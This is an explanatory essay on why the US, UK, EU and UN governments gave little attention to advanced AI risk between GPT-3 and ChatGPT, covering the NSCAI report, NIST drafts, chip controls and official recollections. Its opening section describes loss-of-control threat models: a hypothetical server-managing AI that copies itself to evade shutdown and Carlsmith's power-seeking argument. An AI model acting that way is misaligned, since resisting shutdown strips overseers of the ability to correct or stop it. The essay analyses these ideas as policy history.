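# Why governments were slow to take up advanced AI risk before ChatGPT, 2020 to 2022

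## What advanced AI risk meant in 2020 to 2022

Advanced AI risk is the risk of catastrophe, through misuse or loss of control, from AI systems much more capable than those of 2020 to 2022. Between mid-2020, when OpenAI released its GPT-3 model, and 30 November 2022, when it released ChatGPT, a small number of researchers, companies and advisers believed such systems were coming and governments should prepare. Governments wrote a good deal of AI policy in those years, but little of it addressed this risk. Whether they were slow depends on how much anyone could see at the time and which officials had the power to respond.

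### The technology and its vocabulary

A large language model is an AI model that learns to predict text. It is trained on a large amount of writing, and training adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until its predictions improve. Earlier language models usually needed thousands of worked examples and further training for each new task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that GPT-3 could often perform a new task with few or no examples and no further training. A user could type a few English sentences with their French translations, then another English sentence, and the model would supply the French. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent correctly without examples. With examples it answered 71.2 per cent correctly, the best result then known for a model that could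 not look anything up. It still struggled with some tests, including judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Scaling means making AI models more capable by training larger models on more data with more computing power. The standard example is the step from GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The two models had similar designs, but GPT-2 mostly lacked GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey from Stanford University.

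Some researchers had grounds to expect more of the same. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the "loss" of many models, a score for how badly each one predicts text. Where neither data nor computing power held a model back, the loss L fell as the number of parameters N rose, by a simple rule with a constant K:

L(N) = (K / N)^0.076

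Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a reduction of about 5 per cent. A hundredfold increase cuts the loss by about 30 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues found such trends across a range of more than a millionfold and saw no sign of flattening at the upper end, though they noted that the curve must flatten eventually.

However, the rule predicts a model's loss, not its specific skills. People who accepted the same curve could disagree completely about whether further scaling would produce a better autocomplete or a machine that could run a laboratory. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), an account of a discussion among researchers, reports that participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities had come merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue well past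 GPT-3.

GPT-3 was also a general-purpose model, which means that developers could adapt it to many different uses. One could use it to answer emails and another to make up adventure stories. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models called such models "foundation models" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Its researchers warned that any defect in a foundation model passes to everything that people build on it, and that nobody yet clearly understood how these models work, when they fail or "what they are even capable of".

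Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. A single such system could draft a contract, find a software bug and design a chemistry experiment, each as well as a professional. No such system existed in 2022. Definitions varied. METR's *AGI*, a short guide from a non-profit that tests AI models, explains that some are based on ability and others on economic effect. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

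### Misuse and loss of control

Catastrophic misuse means using a capable AI system to do harm on a very large scale. The usual example is a small group without scientific training that uses an AI model as an expert tutor to get through steps in making a pathogen that it could not manage alone. In 2020 this was a worry about later systems. One model's developers still counted three-digit arithmetic among its achievements, and it could not have taught anyone virology at an expert level.

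Loss of control is harder to picture. The concern begins with alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a small alignment failure. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Fetching the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward during training, so the researchers discovered which goal the agent had learned only after they moved the coin.

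Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. For example, a system that manages a company's servers might have a goal its owners did not intend, and might copy itself elsewhere before they try to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for such a scenario: the system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must have deployed it where it has enough access to do damage. No system from 2020 to 2022 came close to meeting the first condition.

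The case for taking the possibility seriously anyway was an argument about the future, and Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the fullest version from the period. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lays out its steps in a table. The argument is that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. Some of these systems will be misaligned and will seek power as a means to their goals. This doesn't require malice, since most goals are easier to reach with more money and computers, and harder to reach once someone has shut the system down. Some of the power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers humanity, which would be an existential catastrophe.

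Carlsmith put a probability on each premise. If each figure assumes that the earlier premises hold, multiplying them gives the probability that all the premises are true, so a reader who strongly doubts one premise can reject the conclusion without disputing the rest. Experts disagreed, and still disagree, about which premises hold. Some think extinction is a plausible outcome, while others, as Bengio and colleagues report, expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found that "loss of control" still had no common, clear definition in November 2025, and officials in 2021 had even less material to draw on.

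Both worries differ from near-term harms, which come from AI already in use. Suppose a hiring tool learns from a firm's past decisions and marks down women because the firm used to hire few of them. The tool exists, the rejected women can complain, discrimination law applies, and the firm can withdraw the tool. None of this applied to advanced AI risk. Nobody had yet built the dangerous system, so it had no victims, and the worst outcomes would leave no chance to correct the mistake.

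People at the time did not always distinguish near-term harms from loss of control. The GPT-3 paper's discussion of broader impacts has three headings, for misuse, bias and energy use, and none for loss of control. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) suggested that the founders' likely reason for starting the company was the harmful biases that language models absorb from the internet. A congressional aide who read only these could reasonably have concluded that "AI safety" meant near-term harms.

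### What the laboratories released

Brown and colleagues published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, and the AI Index dates the model's unveiling to July. GPT-3 was new in that one model could attempt, without retraining, almost any task a user could put into words.

Anthropic was founded at the beginning of 2021, led by Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, formerly OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine other OpenAI employees went with them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Anthropic was new in that it made safety its stated purpose and planned to pursue it by building large models itself. On 10 August 2021 OpenAI (2021) gave outside developers access to an improved version of Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that turned instructions in plain English into working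 computer code. OpenAI said that GPT-3 could affect the world only through the mind of a reader, whereas Codex could issue commands to other software.

In 2022 the public could see the progress for the first time, because much of it came as pictures. OpenAI had shown DALL·E, which made images from a written description, in January 2021. DALL·E 2, which Fortune (2022) reported on 6 April, made photorealistic ones. Language models kept growing too. Also in April, Google announced PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3, and did better on problems that take several steps of reasoning. On 22 August the London company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, another image generator. The programmer Simon Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the crucial difference was that the company gave away the whole model. Anybody with a good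 enough graphics card could run it at home, and Stability AI told users in its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that they could adjust its safety filter's settings.

ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. It was a refined version of a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training early that year, according to OpenAI's launch post (OpenAI, 2022). The underlying ability was therefore months old, but the conversational format and free public access were new. Even OpenAI did not foresee that a million people would try it within five days. When employees bet on how many would do so in the first week, the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that Willison (2023) quotes.

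### Who could have acted

The main frontier laboratories, the companies that trained the most capable models of the time, were OpenAI, which had close ties to Microsoft; DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent; and Anthropic. They built the technology and also issued many of the warnings about it. In its charter, OpenAI commits to trying to build AGI but also expresses concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It adds that advocacy alone would be insufficient and that it must stay at the cutting edge. OpenAI could hold these views sincerely and still have a commercial interest in them.

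Outside the laboratories, a small community of researchers and non-profits worked on AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had worked on the problem since before large language models existed. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, founded in 2019, wrote for a Washington audience. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that drew on the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May 2021. Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up in 2018 and which had delivered its final report two months before the funding announcement.

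Five parts of the US government had powers relevant to advanced AI risk. The White House could set priorities and issue executive orders. Congress could legislate, hold hearings and pay for research. The Department of Defense bought and fielded AI and could attach conditions to its purchases, and the State Department could raise the subject with allies and China. The Department of Commerce controlled exports of the chips that companies need to train large models, and it housed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary technical standards.

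### Four stages of official attention

A government can be slow at any of four stages in taking up a risk: learning of it, agreeing that it is serious, giving someone responsibility for it, and acting on it.

| Stage | What it looks like | What "slow" means here |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | An official has heard the argument and could repeat it | The argument did not reach the right people |
| Agreeing | The official thinks the risk deserves time that other problems also need | People heard the argument and doubted it, rightly or wrongly |
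| Giving responsibility | A named office has the job, with staff and a budget | The risk fell outside everybody's job |
| Acting | The office uses a power, such as a rule, a test or a treaty | The office moved late, or the law gave it nothing to move with |

A State Department adviser working on telecommunications treaties in 2021 could have read Carlsmith and found the argument persuasive, but she would have had no authority to act on it. At most, she could have written a memorandum to somebody who might not have had it either. Some officials had reached the first stage, awareness, well before GPT-3, since papers for the White House and the Defense Department had discussed AGI in 2016 and 2017. Governments also don't always go through the stages in order. The Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and nobody there needed to hold any view about loss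 of control to do so.

Witnesses are also more reliable about some stages than others. Much of the testimony about these years comes from people who gave the briefings. They can report who heard the argument but are less able to say who believed it, and some had a company or cause that benefits from a story about ignored warnings.

Five explanations of the delay compete, and each puts the blockage in a different place:

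- Officials could not see what the laboratories saw, because the best evidence of where AI was heading lay inside a few private companies.
- Officials heard the warnings in a language they did not share, so that talk of AGI and alignment never turned into a problem they knew how to handle.
- Some officials understood and were persuaded, but no office had responsibility for the risk.
- Officials judged the evidence reasonably, since the systems of the day were weak and the forecasts disputed.
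- The people who were worried held back, and never put to governments the full case that they made to one another.

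## What governments did about advanced AI before ChatGPT

Governments published a great deal about AI between 2020 and 2022, but only a handful of the documents mention AGI or catastrophe, mostly in no more than a paragraph. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, neither the American nor the British government had an office whose main job was advanced AI risk. The strongest measure of the period, the American restrictions on chip sales to China, had a different purpose.

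### The National Security Commission's report

The longest American document came from the NSCAI, the fifteen-member commission that Eric Schmidt chaired. The commissioners approved their final report, which ran to more than 750 pages, on 1 March 2021. Inside Defense observed that most of its findings and recommendations concerned competition with China. The commissioners wanted the government to spend more on AI and use it sooner. They asked for a White House technology council under the vice-president, and for non-defence AI research funding to double every year until it reached $32 billion. VentureBeat reported that they called an investment of $40 billion a "modest down payment".

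The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) thought the government was slow to adopt AI. In its *Draft Final Report* (January 2021), the commissioners warned that delay would "push all of the risk onto the next generation of Americans", who would have to use old tools against a modern adversary. They wrote that the AI revolution was "not a strategic surprise", and that they could warn of national security challenges now instead of explaining later why people had ignored earlier warnings. They were mainly worried about Chinese technological leadership, cyberattacks, disinformation and new weapons.

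The draft's introductory chapter had one paragraph on AGI. The commissioners wrote that existing AI had "narrow and deep competencies", whereas people carry skills from one task to another. They expected more general AI to have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security. They wrote that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but that the country should still study the goal and work towards it. The paragraph does not mention danger. As evidence that anyone was pursuing general AI, the commissioners cited two online lists of companies in a footnote, one of them titled "9 Companies Doing Exceptional Work In AGI, Just Like OpenAI". They had access to better sources, since the commission's members included senior people from Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

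"Decades away" fit poorly with another passage in the same chapter, where the commissioners wrote that forecasting AI was difficult and that five years earlier few people would have predicted systems whose text was almost indistinguishable from a person's. They cited the GPT-3 paper. The passage remains in the published version of the chapter, NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, as does a footnote on the limits of machine learning. One limit listed there is that systems learn narrow tasks and fail to generalise to related ones, yet the main finding of the GPT-3 paper was that a single model could take up many tasks without retraining. The commissioners knew of the result but treated it as an advance in language software. The draft's table of current applications lists GPT-3 alongside uses such as spotting muscle weakness in livestock.

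The published chapter went further than the draft on one point. The commissioners acknowledged that AGI could be dangerous and called for research on value alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match human values. At least one reader interested in AI safety thought this was among the first such calls from any leading government. However, the commission could only advise the government, and it put the call in an introductory chapter, before the sixteen chapters of main recommendations. NSCAI's *The Final Report*, an online overview, summarizes all sixteen, and none of the summaries mentions AGI or alignment.

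The commissioners wrote much more about the safety of systems that the government itself would use. Their seventh chapter deals with "justified confidence", which means having good evidence that a system will work as intended before an agency relies on it. Its recommendations cover reliability, testing, teamwork between people and machines, leadership and accountability. A defence official could apply all of them to a drone or an image classifier, but they gave that official no say in what a private company trained or released.

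The fourth chapter, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, comes closest to catastrophe. The commissioners feared that AI-enabled weapons would speed up fighting and leave commanders less time to calm a crisis, and that untested systems from different countries might interact in ways nobody had intended. They rejected a global ban on autonomous weapons. States had not agreed on a definition, inspectors could not verify compliance without access to the code inside each weapon, and the commissioners expected any Russian or Chinese promise to be empty. In place of a ban they made five recommendations:

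- The United States should declare publicly that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China.
- It should discuss AI and crisis stability with both countries.
- It should agree standards with allies for developing, testing and using such weapons.
- The Departments of Defense and Energy should look for technical ways to verify future arms control agreements.
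- The government should fund research on stopping the spread of autonomous weapons.

These proposals address the risk of losing control of a war, and a nuclear war would be a catastrophe on any definition. But that risk has a different cause from advanced AI risk. The commissioners worried that a military would trust a brittle system with a decision it was not capable enough to make. In the scenarios that Carlsmith and other safety researchers described, the system is very capable and people cannot stop it. An official who read the fourth chapter would have learned to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but would have had no reason to ask what OpenAI planned to train next.

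What the commission heard partly explains the omission. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Yll Bajraktari wrote that the staff had consulted hundreds of people from companies, universities, civil society and government, and had met anyone working on AI who would make time. Nearly all of them agreed that AI was very powerful, that the country urgently needed to invest more in it, and that democratic principles should guide its use. He also reported hearing concern that AI, "like any technology", could create new problems. Outside groups, including the Future of Life Institute (2020), had urged the commission to look beyond traditional security threats.

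The government acted quickly on several of the recommendations. Congress had already adopted some of the commission's earlier proposals in the defence act for fiscal year 2021, according to NSCAI's *Preface*. The commission asked for $35 billion for domestic chip-making, and in August 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided more than $50 billion for the semiconductor industry. In October 2022, nineteen months after the commission asked for such a statement, the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions on using nuclear weapons. Each of these proposals had an agency or congressional committee that already dealt with the subject, but the call for value-alignment research did not.

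### Laws and frameworks in Washington

Congress enacted its main AI law of the period, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, on 1 January 2021, two months before the commission reported. It was part of the same defence act, which Congress passed over President Trump's veto. The law created a National AI Initiative Office in the White House to coordinate research across agencies, and an advisory committee of outside experts. It also authorised new research institutes and gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) two years to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. Its stated purposes were American leadership in AI research, trustworthy AI and a prepared workforce. It had no provisions specifically for systems more capable than those of the day.

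The act gave NIST a general mandate to work out what made an AI system risky, which no federal body had before 2021. The White House opened its coordinating office within two weeks of the act becoming law, but the Commerce Department took fifteen months, until April 2022, to name the members of the advisory committee.

NIST published a first draft of its AI Risk Management Framework in March 2022 and a second in August. In both, NIST asked organisations to identify the risks of an AI system in its setting, measure them, deal with them and put somebody in charge of doing so. The first draft's examples of harm ranged from damage to a person's civil liberties to large-scale harm to the financial system. The second draft has the clearest wording on catastrophe of any American document of the period. In it, NIST advised that when a system presents the highest risk, including when "catastrophic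 risks are present", its makers should stop developing and deploying it until they can sufficiently mitigate those risks.

This sentence would have been a very strong rule if companies had followed it strictly, because it covers development as well as release and so could apply to a model still in training. But the framework was voluntary, and NIST did not define a catastrophic risk or offer a test for finding one. A laboratory could endorse the sentence and continue its work, because it alone would decide whether the condition applied. NIST kept the advice, slightly reworded, in the final version of January 2023.

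The White House's best-known AI document of these years concerned near-term harms. On 4 October 2022, a year after announcing the project, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The *Blueprint* set out five principles, which say that people should have safe and effective systems, protection from discrimination by algorithms, privacy, an explanation when an automated system affects them, and the option of dealing with a human instead. One of its examples is a model that many hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model performed worse than its designer had claimed and wore out staff with false alarms.

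The principle on safe systems called for testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards, and the office advised against using a system that failed. This could in theory cover an advanced model, but the blueprint dealt with systems that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services, such as housing, credit and health care. It did not cover an AI system that acts against its owners' wishes while still inside a laboratory. The document also had no legal force, as the office stated at the front.

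### Chip controls and a law on global catastrophe

Three days after the blueprint appeared, the Commerce Department issued rules that restricted China's access to advanced chips and the tools for making them. The rules were far more forceful than any other US measure on advanced AI, because companies that broke them faced criminal penalties.

The department defined the restricted chips by two measurements. One was the rate at which a chip sends data to other chips, with a limit of 600 gigabytes per second. The other was processing performance, which the department calculated by multiplying the number of operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A chip needed a licence if it reached 600 on the first measure and 4,800 on the second. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training large models, sent data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second and performed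 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

624 × 8 = 4,992

The officials who chose these thresholds evidently understood which hardware large-scale AI needed. A month later, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a version of the same chip that stayed below the limit by sending data at 400 gigabytes per second.

The department said in the announcement that China could use advanced chips and supercomputers to produce military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to improve the speed and accuracy of its military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, had already argued in a speech on 16 September 2022 that the United States could no longer be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips and must keep "as large of a lead as possible". In June 2024, Ben Buchanan, who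 worked on technology in the White House from 2021 and became President Biden's special adviser on AI, also told the Washington AI Network (2024) that the controls were a response to China's military modernisation and human rights abuses.

Some officials may privately have had broader aims, and the controls were relevant to advanced AI risk in one way, since they made it harder for Chinese companies to train the largest models. But they placed no limits on American companies, which were then training the most capable models in the world. A government worried mainly about loss of control would have had little reason to leave those companies unrestricted.

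The last American measure, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, covered catastrophes in general. Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced it in June 2022, and President Biden signed it as part of the next defence act on 23 December, three weeks after ChatGPT appeared. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation on a global scale, and existential risk as the potential for human extinction. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of such risks and to plan for them.

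The act does not name AI. It lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and severe changes to the climate, followed by threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies". That phrase covers AI, and when RAND researchers carried out the assessment in 2024, AI was the technology they examined. Congress had thus given a named office responsibility for advanced AI risk, but an emergency planner reading the act in December 2022 could just as reasonably have concluded that "emerging technologies" referred to engineered viruses.

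### Britain, the European Union and the United Nations

The British government made the clearest statement about the risk from advanced AI. Its National AI Strategy of 22 September 2021 said that the government took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes it would bring. The government promised to work with defence and security officials and leading researchers to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. It asked the Office for AI, a small unit shared between two departments, to coordinate an assessment of long-term AI safety across government.

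This led to little that the public could see over the next fourteen months. The government's main statement on regulation, a policy paper published in July 2022, proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, each within its own field. Ministers said they would ask those regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns rather than "hypothetical or low risks". On any ordinary reading, loss of control was a hypothetical risk in 2022, so a regulator who followed the paper would have left alone the danger described in the 2021 strategy. The two documents do not strictly contradict each other, because a government can study a remote danger without regulating it. But the British government knew of the risk and called it serious, and still went more than a year without giving anyone substantial resources to deal with it.

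The European Commission instead began with a law. Its AI Act, proposed on 21 April 2021, sorted AI systems by intended use. The proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and placed detailed duties on high-risk ones, such as hiring and border control. SecurityWeek's *Biden, Harris Meet With CEOs About AI Risks* reported two years later that the proposal had barely mentioned chatbots.

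Sorting AI by use created a difficulty with general-purpose models. A company that sold a program for ranking job applicants had an obvious high-risk purpose and would have to meet the duties. GPT-3 had no particular purpose, so it was unclear whether the law would apply to OpenAI at all, even if the ranking program ran on its model. European governments, which negotiate such laws through the Council of the European Union, noticed the problem and changed their answer over the following year:

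- In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the negotiations, proposed that supplying a general-purpose system should not by itself bring a company under the law. The duties would fall on whoever adapted the system to a high-risk use.
- In May 2022 France, which had taken over the chair, proposed the reverse. The original supplier would have duties if others might use its system for a high-risk purpose.
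- On 6 December 2022, under the Czech chair, the governments adopted a common position that kept duties for suppliers but left the details to a later decision by the Commission.

EU governments had been arguing over general-purpose AI models for a year before ChatGPT appeared, although reporting from spring 2023 can give the impression that ChatGPT introduced the subject to Brussels. SecurityWeek, for example, accurately described negotiators "scrambling" to take account of general-purpose AI. The governments' earlier argument was about who should answer for a biased hiring tool or an unsafe medical device when one company had built the model and another had adapted it. They could take a side without believing that a model might escape human control. Even so, the resulting drafts made the EU the only major Western government in 2022 with a legal text that placed duties on the makers of general-purpose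 models.

In September 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, a broad plan for international cooperation. He called for more work to identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks, and proposed a report on global risks every five years. Elsewhere in the plan, he proposed a Global Digital Compact, which might promote regulation to keep AI "aligned with shared global values". He did not suggest, as safety researchers did, that AI might itself be an existential risk. His proposals also needed the agreement of member states, which adopted the compact only in 2024.

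### The record by stage

The table places each item at one of the four stages of official attention, from knowing of the risk to acting on it. The last column covers only advanced AI risk, so a measure that did a great deal about discrimination or Chinese military power can still rank low there.

| Document | Date | What it contains on advanced AI | Stage reached for advanced AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
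| US National AI Initiative Act | 1 January 2021 | Nothing specific; a mandate for NIST to write a framework on AI risk in general | None directly, though it created offices that could take up the risk later |
| NSCAI final report | 1 March 2021 | A short passage on AGI, with a call for value-alignment research | Knowing, and the beginnings of agreeing |
| EU AI Act proposal and Council position | 21 April 2021; 6 December 2022 | Nothing on AGI; duties for makers of general-purpose models in the later text | None directly; the start of action on the same models for other reasons |
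| UN *Our Common Agenda* | September 2021 | Existential risk and AI regulation, in separate proposals | Partial knowing |
| UK National AI Strategy | 22 September 2021 | A statement that the government takes the risk of non-aligned AGI seriously | Agreeing, with a small step towards responsibility |
| NIST framework drafts | March and August 2022 | Voluntary advice to halt work where catastrophic risks are present | Agreeing in principle; no test and no enforcement |
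| US *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* | 4 October 2022 | Nothing specific; principles on near-term harms | None |
| US chip export controls | 7 October 2022 | Limits on Chinese access to chips for training large models | Acting, for military and human rights reasons |
| US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | 23 December 2022 | "Emerging technologies", with AI unnamed | Responsibility, by implication only |

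No government went through the stages in order. The British government agreed that the risk was serious but did little about it. The United States took its strongest action without having agreed on the risk. The Commerce Department and the EU institutions had the strongest powers but were using them on other problems, and the bodies that mentioned AGI or catastrophe could only give advice or make promises.

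### Two recollections of 2021

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, who took his seat in December 2020, recalled in March 2026 that AI "wasn't that much of a conversation in 2021". It began to come up in Armed Services Committee hearings as something "somewhere in the future", he said, and then ChatGPT made it real for millions of Americans. His remarks appear in Brookings' automated transcript of the event, *AI, Workers, and National Security in a Changing World* (2026).

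Buchanan told the Washington AI Network in 2024 that the administration "was into AI even before ChatGPT" and that the subject had been a priority since 2021. He cited the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* as an example.

Both men had a stake in the accounts they gave. Buchanan was defending the record of the president he was serving. Kelly was promoting his own plan for AI legislation, which would look more urgent if Congress had been slow to notice AI. Both accounts are also imprecise. Kelly's committee had heard Schmidt testify on emerging technologies on 23 February 2021, a week before the NSCAI approved its report, even if few senators went on discussing the subject.

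Both can be right, because they were describing different institutions. A few dozen people in the White House could work on AI every day without most senators noticing, especially when the results were a non-binding blueprint and a technical standard. The administration had also hired people who knew the field, including Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who had studied AI and national security. A senator on the Armed Services Committee would hear about AI mainly when a general or a witness brought it up.

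The two men were also talking about AI in general, and neither claimed that the government was working on advanced AI risk. As proof that the administration had started early, Buchanan cited a document about discrimination, privacy and faulty software rather than, say, a secret study of loss of control or an early warning from a laboratory. Kelly's phrase "somewhere in the future" suggests that he had heard of the possibility but saw no need to deal with it yet, which puts his committee at the first of the four stages. So their recollections agree much more on advanced AI risk than they first appear to.

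### Whether "slow" is the right word

A defender of the governments can fairly object that "slow" is a judgement made with hindsight. In the thirty months between the GPT-3 paper and ChatGPT, Congress created a national AI office and ordered a risk framework, the Commerce Department restricted the chips that large models need, and the European Commission proposed a comprehensive AI law before most of the public had used a chatbot. The State Department also commissioned an outside study of advanced AI risk late in 2022. Governments have often taken far longer to respond to a new technology. Kelly gave social media as the example to avoid, fearing that people look back after twenty years and find that "nobody did anything about it".

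A defender of the governments' record can add that the early work proved useful. Buchanan explained that when the Biden administration decided in 2023 to require safety information from AI companies, the legal authority lay with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that had written the chip controls. The administration put the new AI Safety Institute, which was to set the testing standards, in the same department, at NIST. Officials could move quickly in 2023 because other officials had spent the previous two years building expertise for different reasons. If nobody can predict what form a danger will take, building general capacity may be the most sensible preparation.

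The table supports this argument for AI in general, but much less so for advanced AI risk. Of the nine entries, two contain nothing specific about AGI or catastrophe, and a third, the EU law, deals with the same models for other reasons. The chip controls had a different aim, and the act on global catastrophe covers AI only through a general phrase. That leaves the NSCAI passage, the British statement, the advice in the NIST drafts and the UN's two separate proposals, none of which required companies to do anything. The Commerce Department's later usefulness was also partly luck. Congress had asked NIST to make AI trustworthy, and the department had set out to restrain China, but neither Congress nor the department had planned for the government to want to inspect American models.

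A harder test is to ask what a faster government would have done. One measure was legally available throughout. The order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, which dates from 1950, so the White House could have tried to require reports from the laboratories in 2021 without a new law. But the reports would have been thin. The 2023 order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and GPT-3 had taken about 3.14 × 10^23:

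10^26 / (3.14 × 10^23) ≈ 318

GPT-3 used less than one three-hundredth of the computing power needed to meet the threshold in President Biden's rule. PaLM, Google's large model of April 2022, used about a fortieth. If Biden had signed the rule on his first day in office, no language model publicly known before ChatGPT would have triggered it, so it is hard to call a government slow for not having imposed it then.

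Governments can be criticised more strongly for not giving a team responsibility for advanced AI. A government could have assigned ten people to follow the largest models, talk to the laboratories and tell ministers when the evidence changed, without a dangerous model, a new law or much money. The British government had promised something close to this in September 2021, and the NSCAI's call for alignment research would have justified an American team. Either government could have had such a team in place by the end of 2021, and if the danger had turned out to be imaginary, it would have spent only a few salaries. The public record shows no such team in either government when ChatGPT appeared.

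## The case that Washington could not see what Silicon Valley saw

The simplest explanation for the delay is that officials lacked the evidence. A few private companies trained the most capable models, learned what those models could do months before anyone else, and published only what they chose. On this view, governments were slow because the companies held the facts that would have justified a team to follow advanced AI, not because officials were complacent.

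*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) gave the fullest version of this view from the period. Jess Whittlestone worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark had co-founded Anthropic after running policy at OpenAI. They wrote that technical progress kept surprising governments, which lacked detailed and timely information about AI and relied on convening experts, a method they called "too ad-hoc and slow". Clark knew the problem well from working at AI companies, which were better informed than governments. He also had an interest in the diagnosis, since it made companies like his the natural ones for governments to consult.

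"Could not see" can mean three things. An official may have no access to a model because the company has not released it. She may read a published result but not interpret it as a forecast. Or her agency may employ nobody trained to interpret such results. Each problem needs its own remedy. For example, a law that forced laboratories to disclose their results would do little for an agency with nobody able to understand them.

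### Access: GPT-4's unreleased months

The best evidence for an access gap is GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks, GPT-4 "finished training in August of 2022", and work on a deployment plan began early that month. OpenAI therefore had the model about seven months before the public did. It had already held GPT-4 for more than three months when it released ChatGPT, which ran on a much weaker model, on 30 November 2022.

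OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4 scored around the top 10 per cent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10 per cent. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, GPT-4 answered 86.4 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 70.0 per cent for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was still poor at some tasks, ranking below the fifth percentile in competitive programming and solving only 3 of 45 hard coding puzzles.

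The August date comes from OpenAI, which had a reason to emphasise it, because a long period of testing made the launch look careful. But an outsider's account supports it. Bill Gates recalled in a March 2023 essay that OpenAI's staff had shown him their latest model in September 2022. It correctly answered 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions from an advanced high-school biology exam. Gates had set them this challenge a few months earlier and had expected it to take two or three years.

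After the model finished training, OpenAI kept adjusting it before release, using people's ratings of its answers, and the bar exam score comes from the adjusted version. But the company reported that the unadjusted model did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions, so most of the exam ability was probably there in August.

Even earlier, OpenAI's engineers had numerical predictions of GPT-4's performance, while outsiders could only guess that it would be better than the company's last model. Shortly after training began, the engineers predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power, and the prediction was accurate. Before training ended, they also recorded predictions of how often it would solve certain programming problems, and most of these were close.

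Access did not give insiders full foresight, though. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) explained that a developer can train a model and remain unaware of most of its abilities until somebody happens to ask the right question. They gave language models short descriptions of defendants from a Florida county and asked whether each would reoffend. The largest model was right 63 per cent of the time, close to the 66 per cent achieved by COMPAS, a commercial program for this task. The model also wrongly predicted reoffending more often for black defendants than for white ones. The researchers had not built it to make such predictions and thought nobody should use it that way.

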